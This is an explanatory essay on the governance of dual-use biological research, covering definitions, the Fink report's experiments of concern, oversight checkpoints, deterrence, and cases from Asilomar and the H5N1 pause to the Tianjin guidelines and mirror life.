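# How dual-use biology is governed: from voluntary guidelines to binding treaties

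## Dual-use biology and the people its rules must reach

Dual-use biology is research that serves medicine, farming or basic science but could also help someone cause harm. Methods that help scientists make a vaccine can sometimes help someone trying to make a disease worse. Since the 1970s, governments, funders, universities, journals and companies have responded with a large and uneven set of rules. Some are voluntary professional guidelines. Others are conditions on research grants, checks that DNA manufacturers run before shipping orders, criminal laws, and a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons since 1975.

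At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that no international body has both the mandate and the capacity to oversee all dual-use biology. She suggested thinking of governance as an "ecosystem" of many actors and instruments. Whether such an ecosystem actually controls the risk depends on whom each rule reaches and when.

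### Four terms and one vaccine study

Suppose a university laboratory is studying why a vaccine protects some people better than others. The staff handle a live virus, so they wear protective clothing and work in ventilated cabinets. These biosafety measures prevent accidental exposure or release. The laboratory also vets the people it hires and guards its data, which are biosecurity measures to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release.

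In practice the two overlap a good deal. The World Health Organization, in WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), treats them as a continuum. Protective equipment sits at the biosafety end and information security at the other, while stock lists, access restrictions and staff training belong to both. (Farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" for something else, mainly keeping out invasive species.)

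A laboratory can do all of this well and still produce findings that someone could misuse. A paper that explains why the vaccine fails in some people would help others design a better one, but in principle it would also interest somebody who wanted vaccines to fail. That makes the study dual-use research, which scientists do for a legitimate purpose but whose results someone could also use to cause harm. The term applies however likely or serious the harm is, and nobody proposes to stop a study like this one.

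Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is a much narrower category. A 2012 US policy reserved the term for life-science research whose results could foreseeably be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The policy further limited the category to research that used one of 15 named agents and toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment. The vaccine study would count only if it met both conditions. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" for roughly the same work, and includes the risk of accidents as well as misuse.

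### How a worry became a list

The seven kinds of experiment come from the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Most people call it the Fink report, after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. By then officials were alarmed about bioterrorism, but there was little agreement on which experiments, if any, were the problem.

The committee first reviewed existing U.S. rules. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register certain dangerous pathogens and barred some people from possessing them. Older guidelines on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment. But the committee found no national or international body with the authority or responsibility to assess whether a proposed experiment's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

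To fill that gap it drew up a list of "experiments of concern". An experiment belonged on the list if it would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resist the drugs that treat it;
- make a pathogen more harmful;
- make it spread more easily;
- change which hosts it infects;
- help it escape detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The Fink committee proposed a modest procedure in which researchers would state, on a form they already filled in, whether their project fell under one of the seven headings. Their institution's biosafety committee would then weigh benefit against danger. About 400 such committees existed, most at institutions required to have one because they took money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hard cases would go to a national advisory committee and possibly to the director of NIH. The Fink committee left control over publication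 to scientists and journals rather than the government, because it thought vague categories of "sensitive" information would do more damage to biodefence research than the occasional careless paper.

The list is still in use, in revised form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching unit, calls the report the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of September 2001. The 2012 policy reworked the seven headings, dropping weaponisation as a separate class and adding two others, making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the 2012 headings nearly word for word. In the Fink scheme a match led to a review, but the July 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding work that has or risks one of the seven outcomes and could also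 do significant harm to society. The policy defines such work as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

Many biologists would object that almost all biology is dual-use, so any such list is either arbitrary or endless. The National Research Council, which ran the Fink study for the Academies, conceded much of this. Its report quotes two scholars, Nixdorff and Bender, on the four most debated kinds of genetic manipulation. They observed that laboratories carry out all four every day, and that some of this work is essential for fighting infectious disease. NIH's own biodefence plans contained projects that would have looked "provocative" in the hands of a hostile government. The committee concluded that nobody can draw a categorical line in advance between legitimate and forbidden basic research. It thought that even the most elaborate treaty inspections could not restrict basic research effectively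 without severely restricting research in general.

The objection is right about the word "dual-use" but weaker against the list. A rule for everything that someone might conceivably misuse would cover most of the work in a microbiology department. The list's seven outcomes cover far less, and in the 2004 scheme a match only meant that someone else reviewed the work. The objection becomes stronger as the consequences of a match become more serious. A doubtful match that leads to a review causes some delay, but one that leads to a funding ban can end the project, so the unclear boundaries of the seven headings matter more in 2026 than they did in 2004. A list of outcomes also works in advance only if someone can foresee the outcome, which is not always possible.

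### Where a rule can act

At the 2018 workshop, Charo divided research into five stages: planning, funding, conduct, dissemination, and translation into products. These stages describe a legitimate project. Someone who means harm may skip the grant application and the journal article, but will still need a design, some material, and a place to work. Together, the two paths have seven points at which a rule can act.

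| Stage | Who makes the decision | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The agency or foundation that pays | Refuse money or attach conditions to it |
| Laboratory work | The researcher and the institution's review committee | Change the experiment, tighten security or stop the work |
| Publication and data | Authors, editors and database managers | Withhold details or decline to publish |
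| Design software | The developer of the model | Leave hazardous data out of training, restrict access, refuse requests |
| Purchase of DNA | The company that makes it | Check the order and the customer before shipping |
| Possession of an agent | The laboratory and the licensing authority | Require registration, vet staff, inspect |
| Use | Police, courts and other states | Investigate, prosecute, respond |

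Funders can influence a project early, when it is still easy to change, but they have no leverage over a company that pays for its own research. One workshop participant pointed out that companies also do not have to publish, so outsiders sometimes learn of the work only from a patent. Others replied that many firms had adopted safeguards voluntarily.

Review at publication has the opposite weakness of coming late. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the National Academies workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that a problem found then is a sign that earlier oversight failed. Many journals rely on volunteer academic editors who have little time and know little about dual-use questions, and scientists increasingly post papers online before any reviewer has seen them. The Fink committee had pointed out that by the time a manuscript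 reaches a journal, its authors may already have described the main results to colleagues at conferences.

Buying DNA is a different checkpoint because it applies to any buyer, not only to scientists with grants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes synthesis as the step that turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, and therefore as the natural place for a safeguard. Benchtop machines that make DNA weaken this checkpoint because their owners can produce DNA without ordering it.

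Artificial intelligence can help at more than one of these stages. General-purpose language models can help users find information, plan experiments and work out why one has failed. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, propose new proteins or even whole genomes before anyone orders any DNA. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks rather than physical laboratory work.

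### Four kinds of actor

Most of the people these rules apply to mean no harm, but they may pose a risk by misjudging their own work. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential. Garfinkel says researchers generally want to do the right thing but have no time to think about governance in depth, and may come to see it as one more item in the "bucket of things" that get in the way of research.

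In the standard example, an Australian team modified a mouse virus to control wild mice by making them infertile. The modified virus unexpectedly killed many of the mice, including vaccinated mice that should have been protected. It posed no danger to people, but it belonged to a family that includes smallpox, and after the paper came out in 2001 some critics called the paper a blueprint for terrorists. The team had consulted colleagues before submitting it, and the journal's reviewers and editors had raised no concern about misuse. The National Research Council thought publication was the right decision, since the methods were already in the literature and the result warned other scientists of a possible threat. It also said that earlier published work made the increase in virulence predictable, which seems somewhat at odds with its view that there was no obvious reason not to do the experiment.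 At the least, it suggests that a reviewer who asked about misuse at the planning stage might have anticipated the result. Training and early review can help a researcher who has not noticed a problem, but the threat of prison does very little.

An insider is someone with legitimate access who decides to abuse it. Such a person already has the training, a pass to the building and a plausible reason to order materials, and so gets through most checks on outsiders. Chan and colleagues single out insiders because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which also makes safeguards built into an AI model less effective. The remaining tools are mostly inside the laboratory, such as vetting, stock records and colleagues who speak up. The Fink committee considered it impractical to identify or control everyone in the United States with relevant knowledge, and doubted that monitoring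 them would add much security.

An organised group, like a lone outsider, has to build what an insider already has, but it can pool money, skills and labour. The best evidence of how much this helps comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that started as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995, when its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. It had pursued biological weapons before that attack, alongside its work on chemical ones. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, wrote of the group's "impressive resources" and dedicated personnel. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done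 doctoral work in virology.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. Members of the cult sprayed large quantities of their product in and around Tokyo in 1990 and again in 1993, but as far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, including the sprayers. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account and draws on interviews with key cult members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early part of that study, says he thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous agent. He adds that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. Above all, the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from reading.

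The cult chose not to order its starting material from legitimate collections, presumably because an order would have left a trail, so even the controls of the time may have pushed it towards worse options. The authorities also missed a good chance in 1993, when neighbours of one cult building complained of a foul smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

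Aum had intent and money and still failed, but it is less clear how much comfort to take from that. Bleek himself warns against generalising from one very strange case, and he attributes much of the failure to bungling that a later group might avoid. He counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001. Failure also didn't discourage the cult, which kept trying and then killed people with chemicals instead.

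A state programme has few of these difficulties. It can train its own specialists, pay for its own laboratories and keep the work secret by law. Governments also make most of the rules in the table for other people. A government does not need to apply for grants, and it issues its own licences. Treaties are the main legal constraint on a state programme, but the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons complex ever built while party to the BWC.

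## What makes one rule stronger than another

Legal rank is a poor guide to a rule's strength, although most attempts to sort the rules start with it. Governments rank a treaty above almost any other kind of rule, yet the Soviet biological weapons programme continued in secret under the BWC into the early 1990s, according to Tucker's *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010). A condition on a research grant ranks much lower, but a university biologist who ignores one may lose the money that keeps the laboratory open.

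### Ways of sorting the rules

Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control specialist, edited the 2010 report and a 2012 book that uses the same framework. The report ranks governance measures by stringency. Hard-law measures, such as statutes, compulsory licensing and export controls, are the most stringent. Soft-law measures are voluntary or non-binding, and include industry self-regulation, security guidelines and review of papers before publication. The least stringent measures, which Tucker calls normative, appeal to people's sense of right and wrong through codes of conduct, education, peer pressure and channels for whistle-blowers. *Towards Good Governance on Dual-Use Biotechnology for Global Sustainable Development* (2021) counts codes of conduct as soft law too, which is simpler because neither group creates a legal duty.

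Some measures have no fixed place on this scale. The report's chart puts oversight of research under soft law, while its text lists oversight among the hard-law measures. Either classification can be right because one country may require oversight by statute, another may make it a condition of grants, and a third may leave it to universities. The report's introduction counts treaties as hard law, but the chart omits them.

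Governance tools can also be classified by who takes part. *Models for Managing Change* (National Academies, 2005), the summary of an earlier workshop, divides them into formal agreements between states, arrangements with limited membership, and informal measures such as codes of conduct for scientists. Its example of limited membership is the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls without a binding agreement. *Dual-Use Threats* (Harris, 2016) has a longer list that also includes United Nations Security Council resolutions and national laws. Several workshop participants thought disarmament specialists tended to overrate formal treaties. One comment was that a verification agreement for the BWC would not have been enough, even if states had adopted it.

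Two treaties can have the same legal rank and still work very differently. In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international institutions, compared international agreements by three features: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how firmly an agreement legally binds its parties. Precision is how exactly it spells out what they must do. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply it. Each can be high or low regardless of the others. Koremenos (2011) summarises their idea of soft law as weaker obligation, vaguer wording and less delegation than in an ideal hard-law agreement.

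On this scheme, the BWC is high on obligation and low on the other two. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. According to discussion at the 2018 National Academies workshop, that wording leaves unclear which research is acceptable, especially in biodefence. The treaty also has no formal means of checking compliance or responding to a violation. Koremenos calls this kind of gap "informalism", meaning that an agreement omits a whole design element, such as any provision for punishment. A legally binding treaty can therefore still be informal about how to deal with violations.

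All these schemes describe rules on paper. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) focuses more on what a regulator does when someone fails to comply. In its "enforcement pyramid", the regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, explaining the rule's purpose and asking for cooperation. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil fines, then to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) stresses that the gentle steps work only if the regulator has severe ones available and is willing to use them. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* illustrates the idea with a pyramid for Australian nursing homes in the 1980s. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) adds that the regulator should ease off once cooperation follows.

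Dual-use biology fits the pyramid badly. A nursing-home regulator deals with the same homes for years and can use most of the sanctions itself. In biology, different bodies hold different sanctions. An editor can reject a paper but not fine its author, and a funder can stop a grant but not prosecute anyone. Between states, the most severe sanctions may not exist. Gradual escalation also makes sense only when society can tolerate a few early breaches while the regulator learns whom to trust, and the release of a pathogen is much harder to tolerate than late paperwork.

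### The four components of enforcement strength

Enforcement strength is how much a rule changes behaviour. It depends on the rule's legal force, its coverage, the chance that someone detects a breach, and the penalty for it.

A rule's legal force is the extent to which it creates an enforceable duty. A rule with less legal force can sometimes work better. Tucker cites Stephen Maurer and Laurie Zoloth, who argued that scientists can draw up voluntary guidelines in months rather than years, and that practitioners are more likely to respect rules they have agreed among themselves. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly criticizes formal regulations as slow to write and hard to change when the technology moves on. But nobody has to join a voluntary scheme, so cheats and free riders can stay out. Tucker also thinks scientists and companies are less hostile to binding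 rules than people assume. A rule that covers a whole industry gives every firm the same costs, and firms mostly object to regulation by people who do not understand the technology.

Voluntary rules make sense where most people want to comply and the methods change every year, but they offer little protection against someone who does not want to comply.

A rule's coverage is the share of the relevant people, places and materials it applies to. Companies that make DNA to order operate in China and India as well as in the United States, Europe and Japan. Tucker warns that rules in only a few countries might push illicit buyers towards unregulated suppliers. Michael Moodie, who reviewed Tucker's 2012 book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, expected unscrupulous people to work mainly where no such rules exist. Biologists also often have several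 ways to reach the same result, so a rule that blocks only one may achieve little unless it applies at a step nobody can avoid.

Countries disagree on what the rules should cover. The United States lists the bacterium *Burkholderia pseudomallei* as a controlled agent because of its dual-use potential. In Singapore, where it lives in the soil, the 2005 workshop found that people thought of it as a source of natural disease. The National Academies' *The Current Governance Landscape* (2018) notes that only a limited number of countries explicitly mention dual use in their rules for life-science research. Most countries rely on rules they wrote for other purposes, such as controlling pathogens, genetically modified organisms and exports.

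Biology compares worst with nuclear technology on the chance of detection. Highly enriched uranium has to be manufactured, which is difficult and expensive, and it gives off radiation that instruments can detect from a distance. Dangerous bacteria and viruses occur in nature and have many legitimate uses. They also multiply, so an inspector cannot account for them by quantity, and no instrument can detect them from a distance. In his preface to Harris's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), Robert Rosner pointed out that models of effective governance assume that violators can be identified and punished. He judged it far harder to trace an act to its source in biology than in the nuclear field.

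Detection inside a laboratory is hard for a different reason: only specialists can tell what other specialists are doing. *Towards Good Governance* argues that training, peer review and expert committees form a closed circle that outsiders, including courts, find hard to check. Vague rules make checking harder still. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for controlling the computer chips used in AI, points out that without a clear rule, a checker has no benchmark for what counts as a breach, which is equally true in biology.

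The penalty is whatever the offender stands to lose, whether or not a court imposes it. It can be a prison sentence or the loss of a grant, a licence or a reputation. The same penalty can hurt one offender badly and another not at all.

Rule-makers can't set these components freely, because some technologies are easier to govern than others. For the 2012 book, Tucker's team rated 14 technologies on their risk of misuse and how easy they are to govern. To judge governability, the team considered how mature each technology was, how many disciplines it combined, how fast it was changing, how widely it had spread, and whether it consisted mostly of hardware or information. Only one technology, a type of miniature chemical reactor, scored high on both risk and governability. Viral genome synthesis was among five with a mix of high and medium scores. Moodie wondered whether an equally expert group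 would have reached the same ratings. He also complained that the book repeatedly recommended tailored packages of measures but gave almost no guidance on designing them.

The table compares the main kinds of rule. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual countries and schemes differ.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct or voluntary guideline | Nobody in law; in practice, those who accept it | Colleagues and professional bodies, if anyone | Reputation, sometimes membership |
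| Journal policy | Authors who submit to that journal | Editors and reviewers | Rejection, or removal of details |
| Funding condition | Researchers and institutions that take the money | The funder and the institution's review committee | The grant, and perhaps future grants |
| Voluntary synthesis screening | Companies that have agreed to screen | Mostly the company itself | Standing in the industry, and some customers |
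| Licence or registration | Anyone in the country who holds a listed agent | Government inspectors | The licence, a fine or prison |
| Export control | Exporters of listed goods and technology | Licensing officials and customs | A fine, prison or the right to export |
| Criminal ban | Everyone under the country's jurisdiction | Police, prosecutors and courts | Prison |
| Limited-membership arrangement | Member governments, politically but not in law | Other members | Embarrassment and loss of trust |
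| Treaty without inspectors | States that have joined | Other states, largely through their own intelligence | Condemnation, possibly sanctions |

Neither legal force nor the quality of compliance checks rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. The treaty in the last row creates a legal duty, but checking compliance depends on what other governments happen to find out. A funding condition binds far fewer people, though the funder can ask for records before paying the next instalment.

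### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economics of crime offers a simple way to combine detection and penalty. A rule deters someone who weighs costs and benefits if

chance of detection and punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

A rule deters violations when the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a treaty without inspectors carries a penalty of 1,000, but a violator has only a 1 per cent chance of incurring it. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Suppose also that a funder audits its grants and the penalty for a breach is 100, with a 30 per cent chance that the funder finds the breach and acts. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 100 = 30. If breaking either rule brings a gain of 20, the grant condition deters and the treaty does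 not, although the treaty's penalty is ten times as large.

The treaty's penalty would have to rise to 3,000 to match the grant condition if the chance of punishment stayed at 1 per cent. Raising that chance to 3 per cent would have the same effect. This matters in practice because penalties have limits. A laboratory can lose only the money it has, and there is a limit to how severely other states will punish a government.

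The 1 per cent chance of punishment is the chance that a violation is detected multiplied by the chance that a detected violation is punished. For example, other states might detect one violation in ten and punish one in ten of those. Even if they detected every violation, the expected penalty would be only 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, a tenth of the nominal figure. Better inspection therefore achieves less than one might expect if governments are unwilling to act on the results. They often have reason to hesitate, since sanctions usually also hurt the countries that impose them.

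The expected penalty also depends on whom the rule covers. A laboratory that takes no public money faces no penalty under the grant condition, however often the funder audits the laboratories it funds.

Deterrence by punishment assumes that a potential offender calculates, has a rough idea of the odds and has something to lose. Ideologically driven people such as Aum Shinrikyo's members may not fit that description, because a prison term matters little to them compared with their cause. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a less clear case. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them, but he killed himself in July 2008 before any trial, and some people still doubt his guilt. If the FBI was right, the threat of punishment did not stop an insider, and the investigation took almost seven years to reach him. Rules that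 restrict access to materials are more useful against such people, because they make an attack harder even for someone who does not fear punishment.

States can shield themselves from detection and punishment. A government can classify the evidence and tell its police not to investigate, and powerful allies may block a response abroad. Penalties do not always work even against open defiance, and Rosner cites the failure of internationally supported sanctions to curb North Korea's nuclear ambitions. But he also calls it remarkable that major violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remain very few. If fear of punishment were the only reason to comply, such weak enforcement should have produced more cheating. Many governments presumably comply because they do not want the weapons or because they value their reputation. The deterrence condition leaves out those motives, so relying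 on it can mean underrating a treaty that most members are content to obey.

The condition does not apply to honest mistakes, because people who do not foresee a result, like the Australian mouse-virus team, have no gain to weigh against a penalty. Heavy penalties might even do harm if they led researchers to keep quiet about unexpected findings. Braithwaite (2018) warns against both too much deterrence and too little, and argues for the minimum that is sufficient, combined with support and persuasion. This approach is better suited to careless people than to malicious ones.

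### Why the range is not a single line

The rules broadly range in legal form from voluntary guidelines to treaties. Several cases do not fit the common assumption that rules get stronger along that range.

The strength of a rule depends partly on who might break it. A grant condition is an agreement between a funder and an institution, and ranks well below a statute or a treaty. But many academic laboratories pay their staff and buy their supplies with grants, so a funder can close such a laboratory by withdrawing the money, without proving a crime or going to court. The Biological Weapons Convention binds states and has no comparable direct effect on a laboratory. For a company that funds its own research, a national law that implements the treaty's ban is the stronger rule, because the grant condition does not apply.

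A rule can also gain force when another body adopts it, even if its wording hardly changes. The Australia Group's standards are soft law, so they do not legally bind its members. Once a government writes such standards into its export regulations, however, they become hard law for exporters, and a company that ships a listed item without a licence may commit an offence. *Towards Good Governance* names Chinese and US export regulations among the laws that have adopted international standards in this way.

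Courts can make a voluntary guideline more binding in a similar way. *Towards Good Governance* points out that criminal law and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, can strengthen voluntary standards by punishing misuse that causes harm. A laboratory that ignores a widely accepted safety guideline may face no penalty until there is an accident, when the guideline may help a judge decide whether the laboratory was negligent. This works only after the damage is done, and only against somebody who can pay, so it gives institutions more reason to be careful than it gives terrorists.

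Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist whose work Tucker reviews, calls the choice between top-down and bottom-up governance a false one. She distinguishes coercive regulation, which relies on the state's power to punish, from normative regulation, which works through professional standards, and mimetic regulation, in which people copy their peers' good practice. In her account, the softer methods dominate while a technology is in early research, and coercion matters more as the technology nears the market. That order is sensible for commercial products but less reassuring for biology, where an experiment may produce a dangerous result long before anyone has a product to sell.

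Hard and soft rules do not always help each other. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats them as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. Robert Carlson, another writer in Tucker's review, argued in 2003 that top-down regulation of synthetic biology would create a black market in synthetic DNA that officials would find harder to monitor than an open one. If he was right, a rule with more legal force could lower the chance of detection. This was a prediction, and its weight depends on how many buyers would go underground. Honest customers have little reason to leave the open market over a light check that takes a few minutes, but much more reason if they face a long delay or an outright ban.

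## Voluntary guidelines, codes of conduct and moratoria

Ignoring a guideline without legal force has no consequences unless other people impose them, and in biology those people are mostly colleagues. Research fields are small, so the same person may assess a biologist's grant application, review her paper and interview her for a job. Once a guideline is written down, everyone in the field can see what their colleagues regard as reckless, and a scientist who goes ahead anyway can't claim that nobody had thought about the risks.

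Guidelines can also help scientists who would like to stop but fear that a rival will get there first. If two laboratories are chasing the same result and both doubt its safety, both may carry on because whichever stops alone loses. If each expects the other to stop, neither loses much by pausing. The main attraction of a moratorium, a collective pause on a line of research, is that a public pledge creates this expectation. Moratoria are fragile because they depend on it, and one rival who carries on gives all the others a reason to resume.

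A guideline has no effect on people who have never heard of it, or whose employer treats it as paperwork. Sue Meek of the Australian National University, who chaired the National Academies' 2018 workshop, saw no point in a code of conduct if the organisation's culture does not treat compliance as important. She wanted training and outreach alongside any code, and warned against "box-checking".

Surveys and seminars suggest that many life scientists still need training on dual-use research. When the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed American life scientists for a 2009 report, about 15 per cent of respondents said they had changed their work because of dual-use concerns, for example by avoiding a project or sharing less about it. The response rate was low, so the figure is rough. From 2004 Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, two British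 academics, ran seminars for working biologists, first in the United Kingdom and then in more than a dozen other countries. They found little awareness of the dual-use debate or of the BWC. Both later advised on WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which has a section headed "Persistent lack of awareness".

A voluntary guideline gains the most force when a funder or journal adopts it, because the funder or journal can then refuse to fund or publish work that doesn't comply.

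### Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They asked colleagues everywhere, including several of their own number who used the technique, to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 about 150 people from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), they agreed that the research should continue under stringent guidelines. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, and a few of the most worrying ones would remain on hold.

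In 1976, about two years after the request from eleven people, NIH issued guidelines that drew on this agreement and made compliance a condition of its grants.

Berg later described the original pause as universally observed, though nobody was inspecting laboratories at the time. Competition led to a breach of the later NIH Guidelines, even though the field had written those rules for itself. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier. Most people learned of the episode only when a journalist wrote about it later that year.

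Asilomar had several advantages that later efforts lacked. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on a single funder, and the experiments were new enough that no one had built a career on them. The organisers also confined the agenda to accidents and left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the same methods. The pause was not designed to restrain that programme and did not do so.

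### What editors promised, and what flu researchers did

In February 2003, a month after a workshop in Washington, 32 journal editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on research that could be misused. They promised to keep publishing papers in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and to set up procedures for reviewing papers that raised security concerns. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's likely harm outweighs its benefit, in which case the journal would reject the paper unless its authors changed it.

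The editors set no common test for harm and gave nobody the job of checking what each journal had done. In 2011 David Resnik and colleagues published a survey answered by 155 biomedical journals. Only 7.7 per cent had a formal dual-use policy, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed any dual-use research in the previous five years. The lack of policies is partly excusable, because a journal that never sees such a paper has little reason to write one. But an editor without a policy may also fail to notice the paper when it comes. Governments have mostly left this arrangement unchanged since 2003. In its July 2026 policy, which is strict about funding, the U.S. Government tells editors only that they "could consider" a tougher review for manuscripts describing potentially dangerous work.

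The first big test of the editors' promise came in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. They had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. On 20 January 2012, a month after that request became public, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on research into making H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and institutions review it.

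The pause lasted a year. During that time the advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. One appeared only after the Dutch government insisted on an export licence, a requirement that led to a court case. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries whose authorities had decided the conditions for the work, and told laboratories with American funding to wait for new US rules.

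No breach of the pause came to light. This is encouraging but limited evidence of self-restraint, since the signatories included the leaders of the few laboratories that did such work, and the two experiments that caused the alarm were already finished. The researchers also decided when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Critics complained that a group with a stake in the answer had given itself the power to decide. In October 2014 the US government imposed its own pause by withholding funding for a wider set of experiments, which suggests that officials didn't think the scientists' year of discussion had settled much.

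### General principles in place of a pause

More recent guidelines set general standards of conduct for scientists and do not halt any specific research. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) are the broadest example. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific and medical academies, developed them with scientists from about 20 countries. The guidelines grew out of a proposal China made to BWC members in 2015. They contain ten principles for anyone writing a code of conduct, including respect for the law, training, oversight of research at each stage, and care in publishing results.

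The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021, but individual scientists do not sign them. China and Pakistan wanted the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse them too, but it did not. The guidelines affect a laboratory only if its academy or university writes a code based on them, then teaches and applies it. They provide no way to track how often that happens. Their achievement so far is mainly diplomatic, since Chinese and American institutions agreed on a common text when their governments agreed on little else in this field.

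WHO aimed its 2022 framework at an even wider audience. Five working groups of experts contributed, with members from countries including Algeria, China, Namibia, Pakistan and the United States. The framework has separate checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and companies, along with invented scenarios and real cases to practise on, such as the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, called it a "starting point" that each country would need to adapt. That is sensible for an organisation whose members range from countries with large biotechnology industries to countries with a handful of laboratories, but it also means that compliance has no fixed meaning. A ministry can take up two items from its checklist or twenty and still be using the framework as intended.

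In March 2024, protein designers published a set of commitments that scientists sign as individuals. The commitments followed a meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, whose director, David Baker, helped create the field of computational protein design. More than 90 scientists signed at the launch, and the total later passed 170. Signatories promise to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, help assess the risks of their AI models, report worrying practices, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry standards for screening orders.

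The promise about buying DNA is the most useful of these because it is concrete. It takes its standard from the gene synthesis industry's protocol and directs customers' money to the firms that follow it. An outsider with access to a laboratory's invoices could check whether it had kept the promise, but nobody has that job, and the other commitments would be hard to check even with the invoices. As with AI companies' safety frameworks, signatories judge their own compliance. They sign as individuals, so a scientist who moves to a company keeps the commitment but cannot bind the new employer to it.

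### Mirror life

Mirror life tests whether scientists can give up a goal before anyone is able to reach it, which none of these other cases did. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, and some are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism. The first would most likely be a bacterium. Human, animal and plant immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not either.

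In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper by 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), recommended against permitting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and called on funders to declare that they would not support it. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Two of the scientists, writing in Think Global Health the following year, estimated that the first mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away and noted that some of the group had spent years working towards one. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that recipients of a 2019 US grant for building mirror cells were among those now warning against them. Their warning carries more weight because they stand to lose a research programme.

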